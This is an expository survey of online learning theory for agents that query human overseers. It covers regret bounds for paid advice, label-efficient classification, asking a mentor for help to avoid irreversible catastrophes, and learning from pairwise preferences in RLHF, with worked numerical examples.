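Some advisers make consistent errors. For example, a weather model may track every change in temperature but always forecast two degrees too high. Its forecasts may not be worth requesting if a system must use them as they are, but they may be excellent if the system can learn to subtract two degrees.

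*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies online deferral with such corrections. In each round, the learner has its own prediction and may pay for an answer from one of several advisers, human or model. Before seeing the answer, the learner chooses a correction function, which adjusts the answer based on its distance from the learner's own prediction. The learner then makes its final prediction and learns the true value, so each answer it pays for also trains the correction for that adviser.

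Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful adviser looks bad. If the learner stops buying that adviser's answers, the correction never improves. To avoid this, the algorithm bounds the total error it could have made while learning the corrections. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. When judging advisers, the algorithm allows for that much error in their favor, and it buys an answer when the best plausible correction would save more than the fee.

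With high probability, the combined regret from fees and errors is of order √T ln T, measured against using the best adviser and correction in each case. This rate is better than the T^(2/3) for verdicts that carry a fee because the learner sees the true value for free in every round and an answer improves the current prediction. The theorem assumes that the best correction is a fixed linear function of the context, and that the expected errors with and without an answer also follow linear models.

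Montreuil and colleagues compared the algorithm with seven methods that use answers without correcting them. It had the lowest average squared error plus fees on all four data streams. On weather records from Jena in Germany, the figure was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. When they raised the fee fiftyfold, the share of rounds in which the algorithm bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its advantage almost disappeared. A firm can use the true values to check whether corrected answers still beat its own predictions by more than the fee. If it has to pay for the true values as well, the √T ln T guarantee no longer applies.

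### When one answer settles many cases

When policies resemble each other, their number is a poor measure of how much the agent has to learn. Suppose every candidate policy holds back payments whose risk score is above some threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but one human verdict on a payment with a score of 40 can rule out a large share of them.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases on which the policies can produce every possible combination of decisions. For thresholds it is 1. Depending on where it is set, a threshold can approve or hold back a single payment, but no threshold can hold back the lower-scoring of two payments and approve the other.

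The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of cases in a row for which an adversary can keep both answers possible when it chooses each case after seeing the previous verdict. For example, suppose payments have risk scores of 1, 2 or 3, and four policies hold back payments that score at least 1, at least 2, at least 3, or none. The adversary starts with a score of 2. If the right decision is to hold back, it continues with a score of 1, and otherwise with a score of 3. Each of the four possible pairs of verdicts fits exactly one policy, so the Littlestone dimension is 2. For a hundred thresholds it is 6, because the adversary can halve the set six times. For all thresholds on a continuous scale it is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

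The difference matters because the VC dimension is the right measure when cases are random, and the Littlestone dimension is the right one when an adversary picks them. If the firm knows in advance which million risk scores it will see, the possible thresholds produce at most 1,000,001 different sets of decisions. Then ln N is 13.8, compared with 4.6 for a hundred policies, so it takes about three times as many random queries, roughly 69,000, to guarantee an average regret of 0.01. But if an adversary can choose scores as it goes, a learner may have regret proportional to T even if it sees every outcome.

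### A boundary that the overseer never crosses

Far fewer queries are enough if the overseer's verdicts follow a consistent rule exactly. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers customers' questions. The system represents each question as a point in d-dimensional space, then either guesses which of N answers is right or pays an overseer to tell it. It never finds out whether a guess was right. The questions are random, and each answer is right in one convex region, so an answer that is right for two points is also right for every point between them.

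The conservative algorithm stores each point it has queried, along with the overseer's answer. If a new point lies in the convex hull of the points that received one answer (the smallest convex region that contains them), the algorithm gives that answer. Otherwise it queries the overseer. Under these assumptions it never makes a mistake, so its regret comes entirely from its queries.

In one dimension, the expected number of queries is at most 2N ln(T + 1). A rule that approves payments below an unknown risk score and holds back the rest (N = 2) needs at most about 55 queries on average over a million payments (T = 1,000,000). A new payment requires a query only if its score extends the known range of one of the two decisions, and the chance of this falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of payments so far. Réveillard and colleagues also prove that when scores are uniformly distributed,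 any algorithm has worst-case regret of order (N − 1) ln T, though with a much smaller constant.

The two-world lower bound doesn't apply because the verdicts contain no noise. Unlike a toss of a nearly fair coin, which settles nothing, one verdict on a payment near the boundary settles every case farther from the boundary on the same side. It is just as important that the cases are random, because an adversary could place each new payment in the middle of the range that is still uncertain. The learner would then have to ask almost every time or be wrong with a fixed probability, and regret would grow in proportion to T.

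In d dimensions the upper bound is of order (ln T)^d. For a million actions, (ln T)^d is about 190 in two dimensions, 2,600 in three and 500,000 in five, and in six it exceeds the number of actions. Language models represent text in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the conservative algorithm would ask almost every time. Réveillard and colleagues therefore tested a bolder version, which guesses when a point is much closer to one answer's hull than to any other. They ran it on groups of questions from the website Quora, with 1,103 possible answers, and counted a wrong guess ten times as much as a query. The bolder version had lower regret than three alternatives, but they chose the threshold for "much closer" after seeing which one worked best, and they have no regret bound for this version.

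The conservative algorithm never checks its guesses, so it has no built-in way to detect that its assumptions have failed. If the hulls of two answers overlap, something is wrong, but fraudsters could change their methods without causing an overlap. The firm can add random checks of cases that the algorithm would decide alone. If 300 checks reveal no error, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate during that period was below 1%. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks. Testing the assumptions can therefore take many more queries than the 55 needed to learn the boundary.

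### When only one decision is informative

A small Littlestone dimension can also be misleading if the agent sees the outcome of only one of its two possible decisions. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of payment and at most one is harmful. Each candidate policy holds back one kind and approves the others, except for one policy that approves everything. The Littlestone dimension is 1. A learner that sees every outcome approves everything until its first mistake. That mistake identifies the harmful kind, which the learner then holds back, so it makes at most one mistake.

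Now suppose the learner sees outcomes only for payments it holds back, and each kind arrives 1,000 times in a row. If nothing is harmful, every payment it holds back is a mistake. If it holds back at most 500 payments on average in that world, then for some kind there is at least a one-half probability that it never holds back a payment of that kind. If that kind is the harmful one, there is the same probability that the learner sees no sign of harm and approves all 1,000 harmful payments. It therefore makes at least 500 mistakes on average in one of the worlds. With T payments divided into √T kinds, the same argument gives a lower bound of √T/2.

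The firm can solve this problem by asking separately for one verdict on the first payment of each kind, which takes 1,000 queries and leaves at most one mistake. It should therefore use its queries on the decisions whose outcomes it would otherwise never see, which here are the approvals.

### A process that runs continuously

Some agents, such as a factory controller or a trading system, act continuously, but people can check them only at certain moments. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives bounds for this case. The learner can make m queries while the process runs for a time T. Each query reveals the current situation and the correct decision, and the learner keeps the same policy between updates.

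If the process doesn't react to the queries, the learner can divide the total time T into m equal periods and ask at a random moment in each. The expected loss at that moment equals the average loss over the period. Any algorithm with regret R(m) over m ordinary rounds therefore has regret of at most T × R(m)/m. For the weighting algorithm with N policies, this bound is T√(ln N / (2m)), the same formula as for random queries in separate rounds. With a hundred policies and 10,000 queries in a year of 8,760 hours, the bound is about 133 hours of extra errors.

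The method fails if the process can react, because each period has exactly one query. After that query, an adversary knows there won't be another until the next period begins. It can show an easy situation until the query and then switch to one where two policies disagree. On average half the period is left, and the learner is wrong half of that time, so its regret is at least T/4, or 2,190 hours in the example.

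The solution is to start a new period immediately after each query and choose the time of the next query at random within it. The adversary can then never be sure that a given moment will go unobserved. But because periods now end at the query, a moment counts towards the learner's loss only if the query hasn't come before it, which is less likely for later moments. This biases the estimate of the loss. Devulapalli and colleagues correct for the bias by multiplying the observed loss by 1 minus the fraction of the maximum waiting time that had passed.

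With this correction, regret is of order T√(L/m), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the Littlestone dimension. A lower bound of the same order holds for every algorithm, whether or not the process reacts to queries. An adversary that reacts therefore changes how the learner must schedule its queries, but raises the number it needs by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

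## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

All the bounds so far apply to a sum of losses, each between 0 and 1. This suits an agent that approves payments, because the firm can absorb a bad payment, but not one that could delete the only copy of the firm's customer records. An average regret of 0.01 over a million actions still allows 10,000 of the worst possible mistakes, and just one of them could end the business.

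Bandit algorithms learn about an action by trying it, on the assumption that later gains will make up for early mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies *traps*, states in which a learner permanently loses value whatever it does next. Standard algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. Many definitions of regret miss this loss because they compare the learner with the best policy only in the situations the learner itself reached. Once the learner is in a trap, even the best policy cannot recover the lost value.

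Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the learner can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Either action could be the good one, so there are two possible worlds, and in at least one of them the learner has at least a one-half chance of choosing wrongly, with no way to go back. To avoid that risk, it needs help from someone who already knows which action is safe.

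### A model of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set up the following game. In each round t:

1. The learner sees an input xₜ, which describes the situation as a point in n-dimensional space.
2. It either picks an action itself or asks a *mentor*, an overseer with a fixed policy π. The mentor names the action π(xₜ), and the learner takes it.
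3. The chosen action yₜ avoids catastrophe with probability μₜ(xₜ, yₜ), given that no catastrophe has happened yet.

The learner never sees these probabilities, since people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the probabilities for all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's:

R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

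The goal is for this total to approach zero as the horizon grows, while the share of rounds with a query also approaches zero. Ordinary regret bounds guarantee only that the average approaches zero, which is far too weak here. If the mentor is perfectly safe and each of the learner's actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has only a 37% chance of completing a million actions without one. Yet its average shortfall is 0.000001 per action, about 1,500 times smaller than the weighting algorithm's guarantee when people check everything.

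Low regret is of little use if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no mentor is nearly always safe.

The learner also needs a way to apply advice to situations the mentor hasn't seen. The paper assumes *local generalization*: there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

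When situations x and x′ are close together, following the mentor's advice for x′ in x is almost as safe as following the advice for x. With L = 1, using advice from a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

### Why a shrinking share of queries can be too few

Even with this assumption, any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The theorem holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

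The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a fair coin decides which of two actions is safe. The other action's risk rises linearly from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest rise that the proof's smoothness condition permits. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next, so the agent learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's advice in one.

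A simplified calculation shows how the risk adds up. With m queries, the learner can get advice in at most m sections. If there are 2m sections, at least half never receive a query, and there the learner can only guess. About T/2 inputs fall in those sections, the learner is wrong on about T/4 of them, and the average risk of a wrong action is L/(4f), or L/(8m). The risks add up to LT/(32m), so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

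e^(−LT/(32m)).

If m grows more slowly than T, the exponent grows without limit and this chance tends to zero.

With L = 1, a million actions and the firm's 10,000 queries, there are 20,000 sections, and no wrong action has more than a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the learner takes about 250,000 wrong actions, so it has only about a 5% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. Measured as an ordinary sum, its regret is about 0.000003 per action, which would be an excellent result in any of the earlier tables.

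With 1,000 queries, the exponent is about 31 and the learner has practically no chance. The formal proof uses looser estimates but still shows that regret is at least 0.85 with these numbers.

More sections don't always make the problem harder. With one section per action, almost every input would be unfamiliar, but each wrong action would carry so little risk that a learner that was wrong every time would still have at least about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The paper uses about √(mT) sections, which is enough to push regret towards 1 whenever m grows more slowly than T.

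### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

In this construction, the mentor's policy can change arbitrarily between sections, and the number of sections grows with the horizon. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs are *smooth*, finite VC dimension. Inputs are smooth if the adversary chooses only the distribution each input is drawn from, and that distribution makes no region more than 1/σ times as likely as a uniform distribution does.

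The algorithm first replaces the class with a finite set of N representative policies. Then, in each round:

1. It runs the random-query algorithm on these policies: with probability p it asks the mentor, and otherwise it proposes an action.
2. If it hasn't asked, it finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. If that input is farther away than a threshold δ, the algorithm asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and stores the input with the answer.
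3. If the stored input is within δ, the algorithm takes the proposed action.

The distance check ensures that the mentor has recommended the agent's action for an input at most δ away, so a wrong action can add at most Lδ to the risk. If the mentor's policy is one of the N policies, the random queries limit the expected number of wrong proposals to 2 ln N / p², by the bound for best-action queries. The expected regret is therefore at most 2Lδ ln N / p².

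The distance check doesn't produce too many queries either. When the mentor confirms a proposal, the new stored input is more than δ away from all earlier ones with the same action, and the space can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. Proposals that the mentor overrules are mistakes, which the random queries keep rare.

Suppose each input is a risk score between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the mentor follows one of a hundred known policies. For a million actions, the paper's settings are p = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001. With L = 1, the learner makes at most about 920 wrong proposals on average, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 9 percentage points higher than the mentor's. It makes about 100,000 random queries and at most about 21,000 more for unfamiliar inputs, so the total is at most about 12% of all actions.

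For a billion actions, p falls to 0.032 and δ to 0.000001. The guaranteed regret falls to 0.9 percentage points, and queries fall to at most 3.4% of actions.

In n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on L, σ, the class and the spread of the inputs. In one dimension, regret is of order T^(−1/3) and the number of queries is of order T^(5/6). In ten dimensions, this rate gives about 720,000 queries for a million actions, because the number of stored inputs needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

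The learner doesn't need L or σ as inputs. It never observes the risks, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every pattern of risks that satisfies local generalization.

### When the learner misjudges similarity

The guarantee depends on the distances reflecting real differences in risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so a learner can reuse a doctor's advice about one for the other. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, a learner that measures similarity by size alone will apply the old advice to the second spot without asking. A better representation would place the two spots far apart.

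The dangerous error is treating an unfamiliar case as familiar, because this removes the limit on the damage from each mistake. In the example with a million actions, the bound allows about 920 wrong proposals. This is acceptable if each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, but not if one of them is certain to be fatal. The opposite error wastes queries, because the learner asks about cases it could have handled.

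No algorithm can avoid this problem by learning the policy faster. If any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe, the learner must make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general with few queries, even when the inputs are smooth and the policy class has finite VC dimension.

The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored input, not a full description of how the situation is represented. In practice, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have to supply this distance, and the theorem assumes it does so perfectly. Reliable detection remains an open problem. Plaut lists it as the first question of a research agenda in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, and notes that researchers have studied it widely for tasks such as image classification but less for agents.

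### Actions that change what comes next

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely an agent's only goal, since a firm could avoid it by switching the agent off. The 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics therefore adds a reward between 0 and 1 in each round. It also lets each action affect the next state. The agent cannot undo some actions, and it is never reset.

Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one where the mentor acts throughout and one where the learner does. If the mentor reaches "Heaven" in the first round and the learner reaches "Hell", the learner's regret is T − 1, even if it acts perfectly afterwards.

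The proof splits this regret in two using the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the states the learner reaches. One part comes from reaching worse states than the mentor, and the other from taking worse actions in those states. The proof then, roughly, treats a step into a worse state as the catastrophe. One such step can reduce the reward in every remaining round, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the additive regret in the catastrophe model. The total risk therefore has to approach zero, because if only the average risk did, multiplying the total by T would leave a useless bound.

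The learner uses nearly the same algorithm, but Plaut and colleagues count its mistakes more carefully. Because the mentor's own policy is in the class and predicts the mentor's actions perfectly, the number of wrong proposals grows as 1/p instead of 1/p². With a hundred policies and p = 0.1, it is at most 60 on average instead of 920. In the earlier example, this lowers the upper bound on the increase in the risk of catastrophe from 9 percentage points to 0.6, with almost the same number of queries. For a learner that also earns rewards, the same settings guarantee a regret of at most about 6,000 over a million rounds.

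With the paper's settings, regret in reward and the number of queries over T rounds in n dimensions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic and other factors. For a million rounds, this rate is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. The learner could need far fewer queries if it started with a set of the mentor's past decisions, because it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking. The paper leaves this extension to future work and describes the algorithm as not yet ready for practical use.

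### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's earlier method needs no measure of similarity, but it assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the learner has a list of N hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves, one of which is true. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

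The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for several rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose. It updates its beliefs from what it observes and discards hypotheses that become very unlikely.

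This learner can do better than its advisor. An advisor who picks at random among safe actions may earn little reward, but the learner can see from those picks which actions are safe and work out which of them is best. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' model aims only to match its mentor.

Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon T. Regret is then of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4), or about 32 for a horizon of a million. The learner needs so few delegations because it can permanently settle a finite list of hypotheses.

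The constants are much less encouraging. The bound on delegations also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. The worst-case regret bound is informative only if the horizon exceeds roughly N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + the number of actions), even if all other factors are at most 1. With a hundred hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 55 trillion rounds.

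### Pessimism about anything new

A finite list of hypotheses is hard to justify for an agent in the open world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world-models, as long as the true one is on it. The learner selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

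Such a learner avoids novelty, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is worth doing. In each round it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if, under these models, the mentor would earn more than the learner's own worst case by at least a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

Now consider an event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of all customer records. For the true world-model there is a twin that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the learner can never rule out the twin. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models it considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The learner will prefer another action or defer to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time by itself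 is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's probability relative to it. If w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Nobody has to describe E in advance, though the list of models must be rich enough to include the twin.

The learner eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't show how fast this probability falls, so the theorem doesn't limit the number of queries. They point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

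*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds how often a learner that only imitates its mentor asks for help. The learner considers several probable models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose the only actions are approving and holding back, and one model gives approving a 90% chance while another gives it 60%. The learner then approves with probability 0.6, holds back with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. The expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities is finite over an infinite run, so the expected number of queries in T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3).

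In a test on a simulated travel agency, the imitator recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the mentor to choose from. Over 32,768 rounds it asked the mentor for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰ in this example, which is too large to explain why so few queries were enough.

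The table compares the query rates for a million rounds without constants or logarithmic factors, which can be very large.

| Method | Main assumption | Query rate | Million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Advice carries over between similar inputs | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 for n = 1 |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible dynamics | Advice carries over between similar states | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 for n = 1 |
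| Kosoy | Finitely many states and hypotheses | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| Cohen and Hutter | True world-model is on the list | No known rate | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, imitation only | True model of the mentor is on the list | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or too slow for an urgent decision. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; presented in 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The learner has an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each round, it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. The reward for following the policy is at most 1, has no lower limit, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

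Caution alone isn't always enough to keep regret low. Suppose every input lies at a distance T from the familiar ones, and the policy might either earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time. Trying it once adds LT − 1 to the regret in the bad case, while never trying it adds T in the good case, so regret grows in proportion to T either way. If the learner knew that these were the only two possibilities, one answer from a mentor could show which was true.

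When the inputs are random draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut achieve sublinear regret without queries. Their learner follows the policy only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops following it wherever evidence shows that the policy does harm. The region grows with the horizon. The method relies on abstaining being safe, which is plausible for a payment that can wait but not for a car in moving traffic.

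Prior knowledge can also replace some of the mentor's help. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives learning methods for finite worlds with irreversible actions. These methods require a map of which states each action can lead to, but not the probability of reaching each state. Such a map shows which actions are irreversible, so a firm that can draw one may be able to reserve its overseers for those actions.

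## Counting queries when people compare outputs or rule answers out

In the games so far, the overseer revealed an outcome, scored an action or named the right one. People often can't do any of these. Suppose the firm's agent also drafts replies to customers. A reviewer may not know whether a reply deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, but can usually say which of two replies is better. On a question that spans several fields, a specialist may know only that one of the possible answers is wrong. This kind of feedback contains less information than a label, so the firm needs to know how much more of it to collect.

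### Learning from pairwise choices

In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two actions in each round and sees only which one the overseer prefers. Regret includes how far both actions fall short of the best one, so a learner that has found the best action picks it twice and learns nothing more.

The usual description of the overseer is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each output has a hidden reward r, and the overseer prefers output a to output b with probability

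σ(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b))).

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an advantage of one unit raises the better output's chance to 73%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. The model can't represent cycles, in which people tend to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. For such cases, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) uses the rewards whose predicted preference probabilities come closest to the true ones.

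*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models, has two steps. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer finds the reward function that makes their choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to maximize the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the language model as it was before this training. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

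### What one comparison reveals

If people compare the same two outputs n times, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they prefer the better output. The table shows how many comparisons reduce this error to 0.1.

| Reward difference | Chance that the better output wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
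| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

When the outputs are nearly equal, a comparison is almost a fair coin toss. After 400 comparisons, the error in the estimated difference is still as large as the difference itself, 0.1. By the earlier two-coin calculation, even identifying the better output with 99% reliability takes at least 384 comparisons.

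When one output is much better than the other, a few comparisons show which is better but not by how much. At a difference of 10, the worse output wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and only these rare wins distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 9. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty by 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the worse output wins. This is 4 for equal outputs and more than 22,028 at a difference of 10. Its largest value over all pairs, κ, appears in many regret bounds.

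How much a comparison reveals about a reply therefore depends on the reply it is compared with. Suppose two good replies have rewards of 9 and 10. They beat a poor reply with a reward of 0 in 99.988% and 99.995% of comparisons, rates that are almost impossible to tell apart. The difference is easier to detect when the two good replies are compared directly, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

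### Rounds, comparisons and regret

A learner that relies on comparisons has three separate totals: the rounds it plays (T), the comparisons it requests (m) and its regret. Many papers assume one comparison per round and use T for both counts. A firm should count rounds and comparisons separately, because it pays its reviewers for comparisons, not rounds.

Sekhari and colleagues do count them separately. In each round their learner sees a case, such as a customer's question, and works out which actions could still be best given the answers so far. If only one is left, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise it requests a comparison between candidates that are still in the running. Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the overseer prefers the best action to any other, and let d be the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long new cases can keep surprising the learner. Apart from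 logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the bounds are

regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and comparisons ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²).

For d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, these expressions give a regret of 100 with 10,000 comparisons. If Δ is 0.01, they give a regret of 1,000 with a million comparisons, so the learner may have to ask for a comparison in every round. The learner doesn't need to know Δ in advance.

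No such saving is possible in the worst case. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reports that earlier work showed that regret of order √T can require a number of comparisons proportional to T. Similarly, the label-efficient regret rate of T/√m, where m is the number of labels, implies that reaching order √T takes a number of labels proportional to T.

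Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead reduce how often people have to be available. Reviewers compare two whole sequences of actions, and the reward is a linear function of d known features. The learner collects pairs of sequences without asking about them until the answers would increase its information by a fixed proportion. It then selects the most informative pairs until asking about them would provide as much information as asking about every pair once, and sends the selected pairs to reviewers as one batch. Regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of batches grows as d ln T. With ten features, a million rounds and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 170 batches, so reviewers can work through thousands of comparisons in parallel.

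In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, selecting pairs this way gave the best performance with far fewer comparisons than asking about every pair. The preferences came from the task's reward function, so the test did not measure how well people would judge the selected pairs, which may be harder to compare. The factor √κ in the guarantee is also large when rewards vary widely, reaching about 148 for reward differences of up to 10.

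Kayal and colleagues remove κ from the growth of regret when the goal is to find the best of many options, such as the best prompt for a language model. Their learner works in stages. Within each stage, it asks about the pair whose comparison it is least able to predict. At the end of the stage, it drops every option that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining options become more alike, so later comparisons avoid the flat part of the curve. A million comparisons take at most six stages.

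Kayal and colleagues' learner requests one comparison per round, and its regret over T rounds is of order √(ΓT), where Γ measures how complex the reward function can be. If rewards are linear in d features, the learner needs about d/ε² comparisons to find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most ½ + ε. A learner that received numerical scores instead would need a number of the same order. The guarantee holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, and Kayal and colleagues argue informally that it is tight, because the known lower bound assumes a different kind of noise.

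All of these regret bounds include the outputs that the learner tries while learning, which is appropriate if customers receive those outputs. If the firm collects its comparisons before launch, only the final policy matters. Roy and colleagues study this *simple regret*, the expected shortfall of the policy that the learner recommends after m comparisons. They prove upper and lower bounds of order √(d/m), where d is the Natarajan dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to more than two actions.

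A simplified version of their lower bound works like the earlier one for six kinds of action. Questions come in d equally common kinds, and for each kind, one of two language models writes replies that are better by Δ. Each comparison adds about Δ²/2 to the relative entropy. With m comparisons and Δ = √(d/m), the learner therefore picks the wrong model at least a quarter of the time, and its average shortfall is at least √(d/m)/4. For six kinds of question and a target of 0.01, it needs at least 3,750 comparisons. The minimum for labels was 940, but the two targets are equivalent only if one unit of reward counts as much as the worst mistake.

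Roy and colleagues' learner chooses pairs of models with probability proportional to its estimate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other. It therefore picks an evenly matched pair 2.8 times as often as one in which the better model wins 90% of the time. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, this rule often did much better than choosing pairs uniformly. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. With five models and preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the lower bound's constant is below one ten-millionth and the upper bound's is above 800.

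### Logarithmic regret under a penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that regret in RLHF can grow as ln T, which seems to contradict the lower bound of order √T. But they measure regret on a different objective, the one that developers use in training:

expected reward − (1/η) × relative entropy from the reference model.

The smaller η is, the stronger the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(ηr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response's probability changes by at most a factor of e^η. The learner therefore keeps producing every response the reference model would, and gets information about all of them without deliberate exploration.

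The penalty also makes the loss from small errors much smaller. Suppose there are two responses, the reference model chooses each half the time, and the learner's estimate of their reward difference is off by e. Its policy then puts slightly wrong probabilities on the two responses, which lowers the penalised objective by at most about ηe²/8. After t comparisons e² is of order 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows like ln T. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the better response, and a learner that picks the worse one loses the whole reward difference. After t comparisons, the learner may still be unable to tell which response is better if the difference is of order 1/√t, so these losses can add up to order √T.

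A policy can have low regret on the penalised objective but high regret on the ordinary one. If the two responses differ by one unit in reward and η = 1, the best penalised policy gives the worse response 27% of the time. Over a million rounds, its penalised regret is zero and its ordinary regret is about 269,000.

When the penalty is weak enough, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in an ordinary bandit. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner that sees noisy rewards for K actions instead of comparisons. A larger η means a weaker penalty. When η is below about √(T/K), penalised regret over T rounds is at least of order ηK ln T, and the paper's algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of that. When η is larger, the regret is of order √(KT). For a hundred actions and a million rounds,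 the change comes at about η = 100.

With two responses, the ordinary shortfall of the best penalised policy can be as large as 0.28/η per round. Keeping the total shortfall at order √T requires η to be of order √T. At that value of η, the √T lower bound also applies to the penalised objective.

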